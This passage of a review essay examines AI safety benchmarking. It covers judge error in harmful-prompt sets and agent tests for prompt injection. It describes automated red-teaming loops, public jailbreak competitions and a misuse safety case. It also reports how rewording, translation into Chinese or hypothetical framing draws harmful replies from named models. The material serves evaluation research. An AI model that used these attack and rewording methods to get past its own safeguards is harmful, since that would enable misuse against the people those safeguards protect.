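Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can still rank models on overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but it can't show that one model is safer than another in a particular respect. Their results also depend on how HELM Safety grades replies. Two language models scored each reply, and the auditors counted it as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score. HarmBench's original grader might have produced a different pattern.

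### Tests of agents

Scores are even less interchangeable for agents, models that use tools and take actions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

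R-Judge's usual score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that called every record unsafe would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 score of

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, even though all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. The fault is in the scoring rule, so the records may be good.

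The tests also rank the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89, but correctly labelled only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of each harmful task the agent completes, not on whether it refuses, so an agent too weak to finish the task also scores as safe.

Wang and colleagues object to using one score as a general measure of an agent's safety. They don't conclude that any of the tests is invalid, because the tests measure different behaviours. They also warn that small audits can mislead. With seven models, they found what looked like a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse, and 0 no relation). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave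 a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### How the judge can make two sets look different

People usually compare harmful-prompt sets using each set's own judge, so a difference in scores may come from the prompts or from the judge. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated these two effects. They used all five judges from five sets to grade the replies to each set's prompts, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and judge for each of 13 open models. The categories in all five sets come from the usage policies of major AI companies. Each model answered each prompt once, so all five judges graded the same replies.

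One of the sets, ForbiddenQuestions, shows how much the judge can matter. These are the shares of replies to its prompts that each judge counted as harmful:

| Judge taken from | What counts as harmful | Replies counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
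| HEx-PHI | Substantial help that breaks a policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

When scored with JailbreakBench's judge, the ForbiddenQuestions prompts did worse than JailbreakBench's own, even though the published scores were 97% for ForbiddenQuestions and 20% for JailbreakBench.

Across all the sets, changing the judge moved a model's score more than changing the prompts. The typical spread was 0.155 for judges and 0.099 for prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern held for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive because their sample was small. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the rankings, while those in the middle moved around, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. This instability is a problem for buyers, who probably need help choosing between models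 in the middle.

These differences come partly from the judges' definitions, but judges' errors can also cause them. The formula given earlier, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), applies to two sets as well as to two models. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 10% of the requests in each of two sets, and the judge catches 90% of these replies. One set has concrete requests, such as requests for working malware, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies. The other has requests about sensitive subjects, where refusals often come with long explanations, and the judge wrongly flags 30%. The reported rates are about 14% and 36%, so the model appears to give harmful help far more often on the second set, although the true rate is the same on both.

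Real judges have trouble with this kind of material. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that judges disagreed most about grey areas such as hypothetical scenarios and explanations of how personal data can leak. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used two judges to grade replies from 21 models. The judges gave similar figures for refusals of innocent requests but substantially different figures for harmful help. Judges' errors can also depend on which model they are grading. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two kinds of judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harmful help, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

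Writers of prompt sets can reduce disagreement among judges through the prompts they choose. Judges agreed most about replies to the prompts in StrongREJECT, whose creators selected requests with specific, checkable answers. They agreed least about replies to those in HarmEval, whose creators used an automatic filter to select highly toxic wording.

How closely the sets agree also depends on the category of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared models' rankings on the same category in different sets. For fraud, the average correlation was 0.84, slightly higher than the correlation between fraud and other categories within one set. For privacy it was only 0.29, against 0.69 between privacy and the other categories in the same set. Privacy rankings were therefore closer to the same set's rankings for other categories than to the privacy rankings in other sets. The reverse was true for only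 four of the ten categories, all narrowly. With just 13 models, the narrow results could easily change, but the gap for privacy is hard to dismiss.

Some results that researchers attribute to the models may also be due to the judges. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three underlying abilities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models across their eight sets. AdvBench and HarmBench both test refusal of harmful requests, but they fell into different groups. HarmBench was grouped with SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (correlation 0.89), while AdvBench was grouped with a set of health questions.

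Each group also has its own grading method. All four sets in the first group are graded by a language model, both in the second by more specialised scoring models, and both in the third by searching the reply for fixed phrases. The grouping might therefore reflect the graders as much as the abilities. A study of 53 models by Desai and colleagues gives this explanation some support. Tests described as measuring refusal often had weak or even negative correlations with one another, and a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests better than a shared subject did.

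### Single exchanges and missing languages

Even with a perfect judge, the sets would have gaps in coverage. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 (68%) relied on single-turn exchanges, in which the model receives one message and gives one reply. Such a set can't test misuse spread over several requests or show whether a model that refuses at first gives in when the user presses it. 186 (89%) used fixed data, so they don't change as attackers learn.

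There is less evidence about language. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* lists a Chinese safety set and calls for more languages and cultures, but it doesn't measure how many sets are only in English. Audits can also leave out other languages. When Desai and colleagues chose their 56 benchmarks, they excluded any whose items weren't in English or in Latin characters, as well as any that needed more than one exchange, so that they could run every test on many models at a reasonable cost. Their results therefore can't show whether a score in English would hold in Arabic or Hindi.

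### What combining sets can repair

One way to address the weaknesses of single sets is to combine several. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. It combines versions of four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when prompts use common adversarial techniques. One of the public tests is based on FORTRESS, the expert-written set by Knight and colleagues, and another on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

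The index gives credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. These exclusions seem sensible given how little the older sets agreed about privacy, but they mean that a high score doesn't show how a model handles those harms.

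Combining sets can fill gaps when the sets leave out different things. FORTRESS leaves out cyber attacks, and the index adds a cybersecurity test. It also helps to include harmless requests, because Al Hasan and Biswas found that how often a model refused them barely predicted how often it gave harmful help. On OR-Bench, Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 41% of harmless requests and still gave harmful help on 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed under 1% on both.

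Combining prompt sets doesn't cover a kind of misuse that all of them lack, and it can count a prompt twice if two sets inherited it. Averaging the scores also hides differences between models. If two models differ by 20 points on one of five equally weighted sets and tie on the rest, their averages differ by only four points. HELM Safety is close to this case because three of its sets are nearly saturated.

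The weights also make the combined score ambiguous. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that does each 90% of the time scores 90, but so does a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers only 72% of harmless ones. A bank might prefer the second model and a chemistry teacher the first, so both need to see the two rates separately.

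Measuring several things doesn't in itself make an index faulty. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs that needn't rise and fall together. A safety index can likewise be a quick summary that people use to decide when to look more closely.

Readers also need to know what kind of system produced the score. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety classifiers. This fits a threat model in which someone determined to misuse a model downloads it and leaves the filters off. The resulting score doesn't show how the same model would perform inside a company's well-guarded product.

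### Comparing scores over time

Defenders of standard sets can reply that an imperfect test is still useful if everyone uses the same one. Kaiyom and colleagues pointed out that developers reported results from a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of safety tests. They cited a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024. If each developer chooses its own tests, outsiders can't compare the results. A fixed public set at least lets them see whether a new model does better than the last one.

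The argument works when the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge always catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful help falls from 30% to 10%, the reported rate falls from 41% to 27%. The reported improvement is smaller than the true one but in the right direction. In general, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR).

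Now suppose the newer model explains its refusals at length, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of its harmless replies. The reported rate rises to 45%, which makes the safer model look worse. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend checking judges against the replies of current models instead of validating them once. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact judge, scoring rules, system prompts and settings, since small changes in these could alter the result.

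The prompts have to stay informative as well. Once nearly every model passes a set, as with three of those in HELM Safety, its scores barely show further progress. Public prompts also stop being informative once they are in training data, so Scale AI keeps some extra FORTRESS prompts private, and Gray Swan keeps all its items private. But outsiders can't check private prompts for the kind of errors that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a public set.

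Item response theory could let testers replace leaked or saturated prompts and still compare new results with old ones. It estimates each prompt's difficulty, so it can put models on a common scale even if they answered different prompts. This works only if enough models have answered both the old and new prompts, and if both measure the same ability. HarmBench's copyright and chemical-weapons requests don't seem to measure the same ability, even though they belong to the same set.

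## Red-teaming studies: finding examples the first set lacks

Testers need new prompts when old ones leak or become saturated. Writers who return to their own threat model tend to produce more of what they already had, whereas red teaming brings in people or models that may try something else. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not this one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) cite this case as a reason to look for such oversights before release.

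### What people contribute

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Ten reused existing datasets and generally adopted their definitions of harm. One said that BeaverTails, a popular dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, mostly restates the same actions in different words. Another found AdvBench repetitive in both subject and phrasing.

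Other researchers built sets from scratch or collected real exchanges between people and models. One of the collectors fixed 22 categories of risk before the sessions began. Another gathered forum posts in which users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot, then sorted what the users had done into six types of risk. The forum approach can reveal a type of misuse that nobody had listed, although the researcher still decides which type each example belongs to.

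The interviews also suggest why gaps persist. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested only single messages. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computing, so the family doctor who would notice the patient with invented symptoms is unlikely to be involved. However, 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so these findings may not apply to large developers or companies like Scale AI, which hired chemists to write its questions. One interviewee, who had run red-teaming competitions, warned that a builder can "never say this is representative", because new attacks and risks keep appearing.

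### The automated loop

People are slow and expensive, so researchers have handed much of the search to models. The automated version has four steps:

1. A "red" model proposes a test case.
2. The system under test replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is harmful.
4. The tester keeps cases that are both harmful and different from those already found.

Perez and colleagues automated the first three steps and measured diversity afterwards. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, mainly for offensive language. To generate the test questions, they gave another copy of Gopher the opening words of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had 500,000 different questions. A smaller model, trained on conversations that people had labelled, flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

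They then used these failures to find more. In one method, they showed the red model earlier successful questions as examples before it wrote new ones. In another, they trained it on those questions. The most aggressive method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the red model for questions that drew offensive replies and penalised it for drifting too far from its original way of writing. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model mostly repeated one successful question about what someone would do if they were invisible.

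A stronger penalty produced questions about as difficult and varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. But about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the red model's first batch and at most 19% after reinforcement learning. People seem to have relied more on provocation, while the model also found innocent questions that drew offensive replies, which supports using both sources.

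Perez and colleagues warn that the red model inherits biases from its training data, so it will propose some subjects much more often than others. The judge can cause a worse problem, because the loop discards any failure the judge misses. If the health chatbot explains how to feign symptoms and the judge classifies the reply as ordinary medical information, nobody will see that the red model found a kind of misuse the first set lacks.

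### Starting from categories instead of examples

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can start from the name of a risk category, such as hate speech. One component breaks the category into specific scenarios, and another writes test cases for them. The system then picks an attack for each case from a library of known attacks, using a record of which have worked on similar cases. A judge scores each reply, and a separate check tests whether the altered case still belongs to the original category. If a relevant case fails to draw a harmful reply, the system tries a variation. If a case no longer fits the category or keeps failing, the system replaces it with a new one modelled on cases that succeeded. A second agent reads recent research and adds new attacks to the library.

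In the first of two tests, Zhou and colleagues gave the system 240 ready-made HarmBench requests, so it could find new ways to ask for listed harms but no new harms. It succeeded on 82% of them against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for the best rival method. Their results show a rival ahead on GPT-4o, by 76% to 69%, although they state that the system did better than the rivals on every model. Its clearest advantage was that it needed only about 82 model calls to prepare its attacks, against roughly 60,000 for the rival that did better on GPT-4o.

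The second test matters more for extending a base set. The system received only the names of 314 risk categories and wrote its own cases. On one small Llama model, these succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for a human-curated set covering the same categories. The new cases are therefore harder, as expected from a system that replaces cases that fail, but they may not cover more kinds of misuse. People also still supplied the 314 categories.

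In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue that methods that start from example prompts stay too close to them. They instead have a model write harmful requests from the viewpoints of many invented people, with no starting examples. A pharmacy worker, for instance, may want different things from someone who runs a building firm. This is a sensible way to avoid the writers' own habits, although the model is still predicting what each character would ask.

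### Deciding whether a find is new

The fourth step of the loop needs a measure of novelty, and the simplest is text overlap. Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which measures how much a text shares word sequences with others in the same set. They compared each question with 1,000 others and recorded its closest match, so a lower score meant a more varied set. This catches near-copies, such as the questions about invisibility, but a reworded question can count as new even when its content is not. "How can I hide income from the tax office?" and "What keeps earnings off my return?" share almost no words, although they mean much the same thing. The measure can also miss real differences, since "How do I report cash income?" and "How do I avoid reporting cash income?" share most of their words but have opposite purposes.

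Embeddings deal with some of this. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually lie close together. A tester can then reject a new case if it is too close to one already in the set. Zhou et al. and Diao et al. both plot embeddings to support their claims about diversity. In the plot from Zhou et al., successful cases from three randomly chosen categories are spread about as widely as the human-curated ones. Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances, so they are weak evidence about how much of the possible misuse a set covers. A given distance also doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in risk. An English request about tax fraud might lie closer to an English request about benefit fraud than to its own French translation.

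A grid makes the comparison easier to interpret. The tester might put categories of harm along one side and styles of request along the other, then look for at least one successful case in each cell. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that Diao and colleagues describe as a search for both quality and diversity, keeps the most effective prompt it has found for each cell, so a thousand versions of one good question fill only one cell. As with the writers' grids, though, the grid leaves out any harm that isn't listed as a category.

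The most technical approach is to look inside the model under test. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a common practice in software testing, where engineers check how much of a program their tests have run. Older versions for neural networks track which neurons the tests activate. Wei and colleagues argue that most of this activity is unrelated to safety, so they first look for the part that is related.

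They feed the model 100 harmful prompts and record its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its middle layers produce. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions in which these states vary most. For a new prompt x, the activation along direction j is

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average state for the 100 harmful prompts, and v_j is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six criteria is the share of the 64 directions that at least one prompt in the test set activates above a threshold. The other five consider the strongest directions for each prompt, different strengths of activation, pairs of directions, clusters of similar states, and unusual states at the edges of those clusters.

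Wei and colleagues wanted a measure that rises when a tester adds successful attacks but hardly moves for rewordings or harmless prompts. They tested it on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using two public prompt sets. On SORRY-Bench, the average changes across the three models were:

| Prompts added to the test set | RACC, average of six criteria | Average of five neuron measures |
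|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts from the same source | +5.8% | +8.7% |
| Rewordings of prompts already included | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| Successful attacks | +7.7% | +9.6% |

The neuron measures rose most with the harmless prompts, which makes them nearly useless for this purpose. On the other prompt set, OR-Bench, harmless prompts raised them by 43%. RACC ranked the prompts correctly. It also rose when Wei and colleagues increased the number of harm categories from two to five and then ten while keeping the test set at 100 prompts.

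Successful attacks have only a small advantage over ordinary harmful prompts, though, and none on Vicuna, one of the three models. It is also debatable whether a coverage measure should reward success at all, since a prompt can break a model with a method the tests already cover. The bigger limitation is that the 64 directions depend on which 100 prompts someone chose. If those prompts are all about fraud and weapons, RACC may not distinguish a request about feigning symptoms from a harmless medical question. Testers also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for closed models.

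### How instructions shape the search

Red teamers, human or automated, usually work from written instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. So two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may have very different instructions.

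In an experiment, they then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five target models, producing 20,812 usable results.

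Overall, 18.3% of attacks succeeded with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the middle ones and 17.3% with the narrowest. The difference was larger for attacks involving physical harm on GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, where 13.9% succeeded with the broadest instructions and only about 5% with either of the others, probably because naming a severe harm triggered refusals. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and less often when they defined harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without a definition).

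The choice of harm affected attack success nearly as much as the choice of model. A typical change of harm category altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model altered them by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, increases of that size would raise it to about 20% and 21%. A developer could therefore make a model look somewhat safer by changing which harms red-teamers are told to attempt.

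The results for examples and definitions are less certain. Some of the five original texts had them and others didn't, so another difference between the texts could explain the effect. Feffer and colleagues also conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, but their experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm the attacks covered. The attacker may have chosen easier harms when given broad instructions. The paper's conclusion still seems right, because red teamers told to look for physical harm will usually not report tax fraud.

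### Why the finds are not a random sample

A search that keeps every prompt that succeeds once can overstate how reliably those prompts work. Suppose a red model proposes 10,000 prompts, of which 100 work 90% of the time and the other 9,900 work 1% of the time. If the tester tries each once, about 90 of the reliable prompts and 99 of the unreliable ones will succeed. More than half of the 189 prompts kept will therefore be ones that rarely work, and only about 43% of the 189 will succeed on a second try. The success rate among all 10,000 candidates was 1.9%, and none of these figures is the rate at which real users would succeed.

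Perez and colleagues' first batch is a limited exception. They drew it from a fixed source before selecting anything, so, apart from the judge's errors, 3.7% is a precise estimate of how often the chatbot replied offensively to questions from that source. But the source was a language model continuing a list of questions, and real users may ask other things. The 40% rate after reinforcement learning mostly reflects how good the red model had become at finding questions that drew offensive replies.

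For their harder test set, Diao and colleagues used a model trained to predict success to pick 820 prompts likely to break all six small models used in development. GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 82% of these prompts, but to only 1.3% of the human-written prompts in StrongREJECT. The selected prompts therefore transfer well to another model, but because they were chosen for likely success, the gap doesn't show that human-written sets make GPT-4o look 60 times safer than it is. This selection also undermines attempts to estimate, from the examples found alone, how many kinds of misuse remain unseen.

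The number of tries changes the result as well. If each try independently has probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 98% over 392 tries, as in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. Over 69 tries, it is about 50%.

The average success rate for a single try isn't enough to work out the success rate over many tries. Suppose one model always gives harmful help with 20% of requests and never with the others, while a second gives it 20% of the time for every request. Both have a single-try rate of 20%. After 49 tries per request, the first has still helped with only 20% of requests, but the second has helped at least once with almost all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect when they took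 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts at various settings. At most settings, the single-reply rate stayed near 20%. But as the settings made replies more random, the share of prompts with at least one success rose, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They recommend that anyone who reports the best of many tries compare the attack with repeating the plain request the same number of times.

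### Public competitions

Competitions produce far more attempts than any company's own red team could. Gray Swan has run 19 public challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. It uses attacks from these challenges in its private tests. Its *Latest News* for October 2026 reports a redesigned competition site, meant to attract people of all backgrounds, with a $300,000 challenge. A wider range of participants could bring knowledge that professional red teamers lack, such as how benefit fraud works.

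The rules still limit what participants can add. In a 2025 challenge with the British institute, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, all aimed at 44 harmful behaviours chosen in advance. Participants found many ways to produce those behaviours but had no reason to look for others. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, helped analyse a Gray Swan competition and found that attacks developed against robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Testers who want examples that remain useful should therefore collect them from the most robust models. Diao and colleagues' prompts did work on larger models although they were developed on small ones, perhaps because they had passed such a demanding filter.

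In Gray Swan's challenge of 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a persistent attacker making 392 attempts would succeed at least once about 69% of the time against the first model and almost always against the second, so the 38-fold difference per attempt would matter much less.

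Another set of Gray Swan's figures shows that real attempts aren't independent. It lists 4,508 red teamers, 5.7 million attempts and a success rate of 2.8%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 at that rate would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. The participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of them, about 26%, ever succeeded. Either most people stopped early or a skilled minority accounts for most of the successes, and probably both are true. Gray Swan also counts each user message as an attempt, so an attack that needs ten messages appears to succeed one time in ten even if it always works. Because the 2.8% depends on these participants and this counting rule, a developer can't use it to predict how the next attacker will do.

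### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards is one way to avoid arguing about attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The one in this paper concerns someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

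Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a novice attacker would need answered. Paid red teamers then try to get answers from the safeguarded model, and the developer records how many requests each one fulfils over time. The red teamers should be more skilled than the novices on average and have at least the same resources. They can also take the requests in any order and start with the easiest, which makes the estimate cautious because a real attacker following a plan could not do this. The developer separately measures how much time an attacker would lose to a banned account and adds it to the estimate.

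The next step turns time into risk. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds with an unguarded model, Q the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The novice makes the same progress but takes longer. The developer combines this with experts' estimates of how many people try each year, how long they persist and how much damage a successful attempt would do. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI model.

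Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs answers to 100 requests, that a novice can get five a day without safeguards, and that a novice who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. The project takes 20 days without safeguards, and the red team's results suggest that safeguards add 40. If 20 novices try each year, and half would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, safeguards cut expected successes from one a year to 0.2. If 0.05 successes a year would have happened without any AI, the guarded model adds 0.15. This estimate depends as much on a guess about how long novices would persist as on the red team's results. If a quarter of them would persist for 60 days, the same results give 0.5 expected successes a year.

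Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also want red teaming to continue after release, because someone may publish a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request. In their example simulation, risk crossed the developer's limit three months after such a jailbreak was published, so a developer that could respond within one month would be in time. The argument is much weaker if a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

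The red team's result also depends on the request set. Clymer and colleagues suggest including every stage of the path to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would use, and hiding the requests from the team that builds the safeguards. The evidence that the set is representative is the experts' own assessment. If they have missed a route, the red team can spend months on the listed requests without testing that route.

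One confirmed find proves that the safeguards can fail, whatever instructions the red teamer had and however many tries it took. If the health chatbot explains how to feign symptoms for opioids, the developer can add the case to its test set and start fixing the fault. But a low rate of finds, or a long time without one, supports a claim about safety only if the requests, the red teamers and their effort resemble the threat. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to make such a claim easier to support when a risk has too many routes to list. The developer can test the harms that should be easiest to get help with, such as those closest to legitimate requests, and argue that a red team that fails on these would fail on the rest. The developer then has to show that it has identified the easiest cases.

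## Experiments on rewording: what paraphrases add

Expert writing and red teaming usually produce only one wording of each harmful request, and a model that refuses one wording may answer another. Paraphrase expansion, which rewords each original request (the seed), is an easy way to check for this. It can also make a small test set look very large, so testers need to know how much evidence the paraphrases add.

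### How paraphrase expansion works

Suppose the seed is a request for the health chatbot to explain how to hide income from the tax office. The tester first collects rewordings of the request, such as a question, a formal version and a French translation. A person, a language model or translation software can write them.

The tester then checks that each rewording still asks for the same harmful thing. One automatic method compares the rewording's embedding with the seed's. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) kept a rewording only if this similarity was at least 0.60 out of a maximum of 1. This check is loose enough that a request with the opposite purpose might well pass.

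Another method is to ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) did this with a small model and tested it on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs the model accepted, people had rated only 64% at least 4, though they had rated 94% at least 3. Keeping only the model's most confident answers improved precision but discarded more good paraphrases. The paper's examples include "Don't let anyone in" reworded as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which changes who may enter.

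The third step is to remove near-copies. Anonto and colleagues dropped a rewording if its characters overlapped with the seed's by more than 0.90. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026; not the AutoRedTeamer team) accepted paraphrases with a text similarity to the seed between 0.30 and 0.88. The lower limit helps catch rewordings that differ too much from the seed. Both checks compare each rewording only with its seed, so two rewordings of one seed could still be near-copies of each other.

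Finally, the tester sends every form to the model and scores all the replies with the same judge, using the same instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge model, all with the same definition of harm. Across these versions, the harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% on the same replies. A tester who changed the instructions between forms could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of rewording.

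The judge should also compare each reply with the original request, as in *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). *SORRY-Bench* found that replies to reworded requests were harder to grade. Some models just repeated a translated request, and others produced lists that looked helpful but didn't answer the request.

### Why safety-trained models make poor paraphrasers

Language models are the obvious tool for writing paraphrases, but developers train most of them to avoid harmful text. Many treat a request to reword a harmful sentence much as they would a request to answer it. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a project that used GPT-4o mini to rewrite toxic posts without the toxicity. The researchers chose that model because it refused less often than GPT-4o in early trials. It still refused to rewrite some posts, which the researchers removed from the dataset.

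Removing the seeds that the paraphraser refuses to reword biases the set, because a model is unlikely to refuse at random. In an invented example, a tester has 400 seeds and the paraphraser refuses the 100 most explicit. The model under test gives harmful help with 2% of those and 12% of the rest, so the rate over all 400 is 9.5%. Without the refused seeds, the tester measures 12% and has lost the most explicit requests, which may concern the worst harms.

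The bias can also make a model look safer. A paraphraser may soften a request for a way to hide income into a question about why people hide it, which a model can answer well without causing harm. It may also return an apology, which enters the test set as if it were a paraphrase and which any model will pass. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models refused even some requests to edit a text. The researchers had another model check each output twice and flagged the output if either check found a refusal, which worked better than searching for keywords.

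Judge models have the same problem. When Xie and colleagues asked a small Llama model to reason before grading, it declined to grade so often that its agreement with people was −0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this by using translation software and a rule-based program, neither of which refuses requests. They wrote all the forms in advance and sent identical text to every model. If they had asked each model to reword the request before answering it, a failure to reword would have looked like safe behaviour. One form needed a language model, and for that they used DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the models they tested.

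### Five forms of 370 requests

Zhou and colleagues published their study in August 2026. They took 370 seeds from HarmBench and AdvBench, with 100 each on physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud, and 70 on violent wrongdoing. Each seed had five forms:

- the original English
- a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back
- a Chinese translation
- a mixture of Chinese and English
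- an indirect or hypothetical version, written by DeepSeek-V3

They sent all 1,850 prompts to five models at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies, and none of the tested models came from its developer, Anthropic. The table gives the percentage of the 370 seeds that led to harmful help.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | At least one of five forms | Safe in the original, unsafe in another form |
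|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 |

The wording that drew the most harmful help varied by model. It was the Chinese translation for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the paraphrase for GPT-4o, and the original for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the original for each model. Only six of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, and in most of those the rewording made the model safer. The only clear increase in harmful help was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. In many comparisons, few results changed between wordings, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

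The pooled results are more worrying because the share of seeds that failed in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share that failed in the worst single form. Between 5% and 13% of all seeds passed in their original wording but failed in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap, even though three of the four rewordings roughly halved its failure rate. The seeds it failed on in those forms were often different ones.

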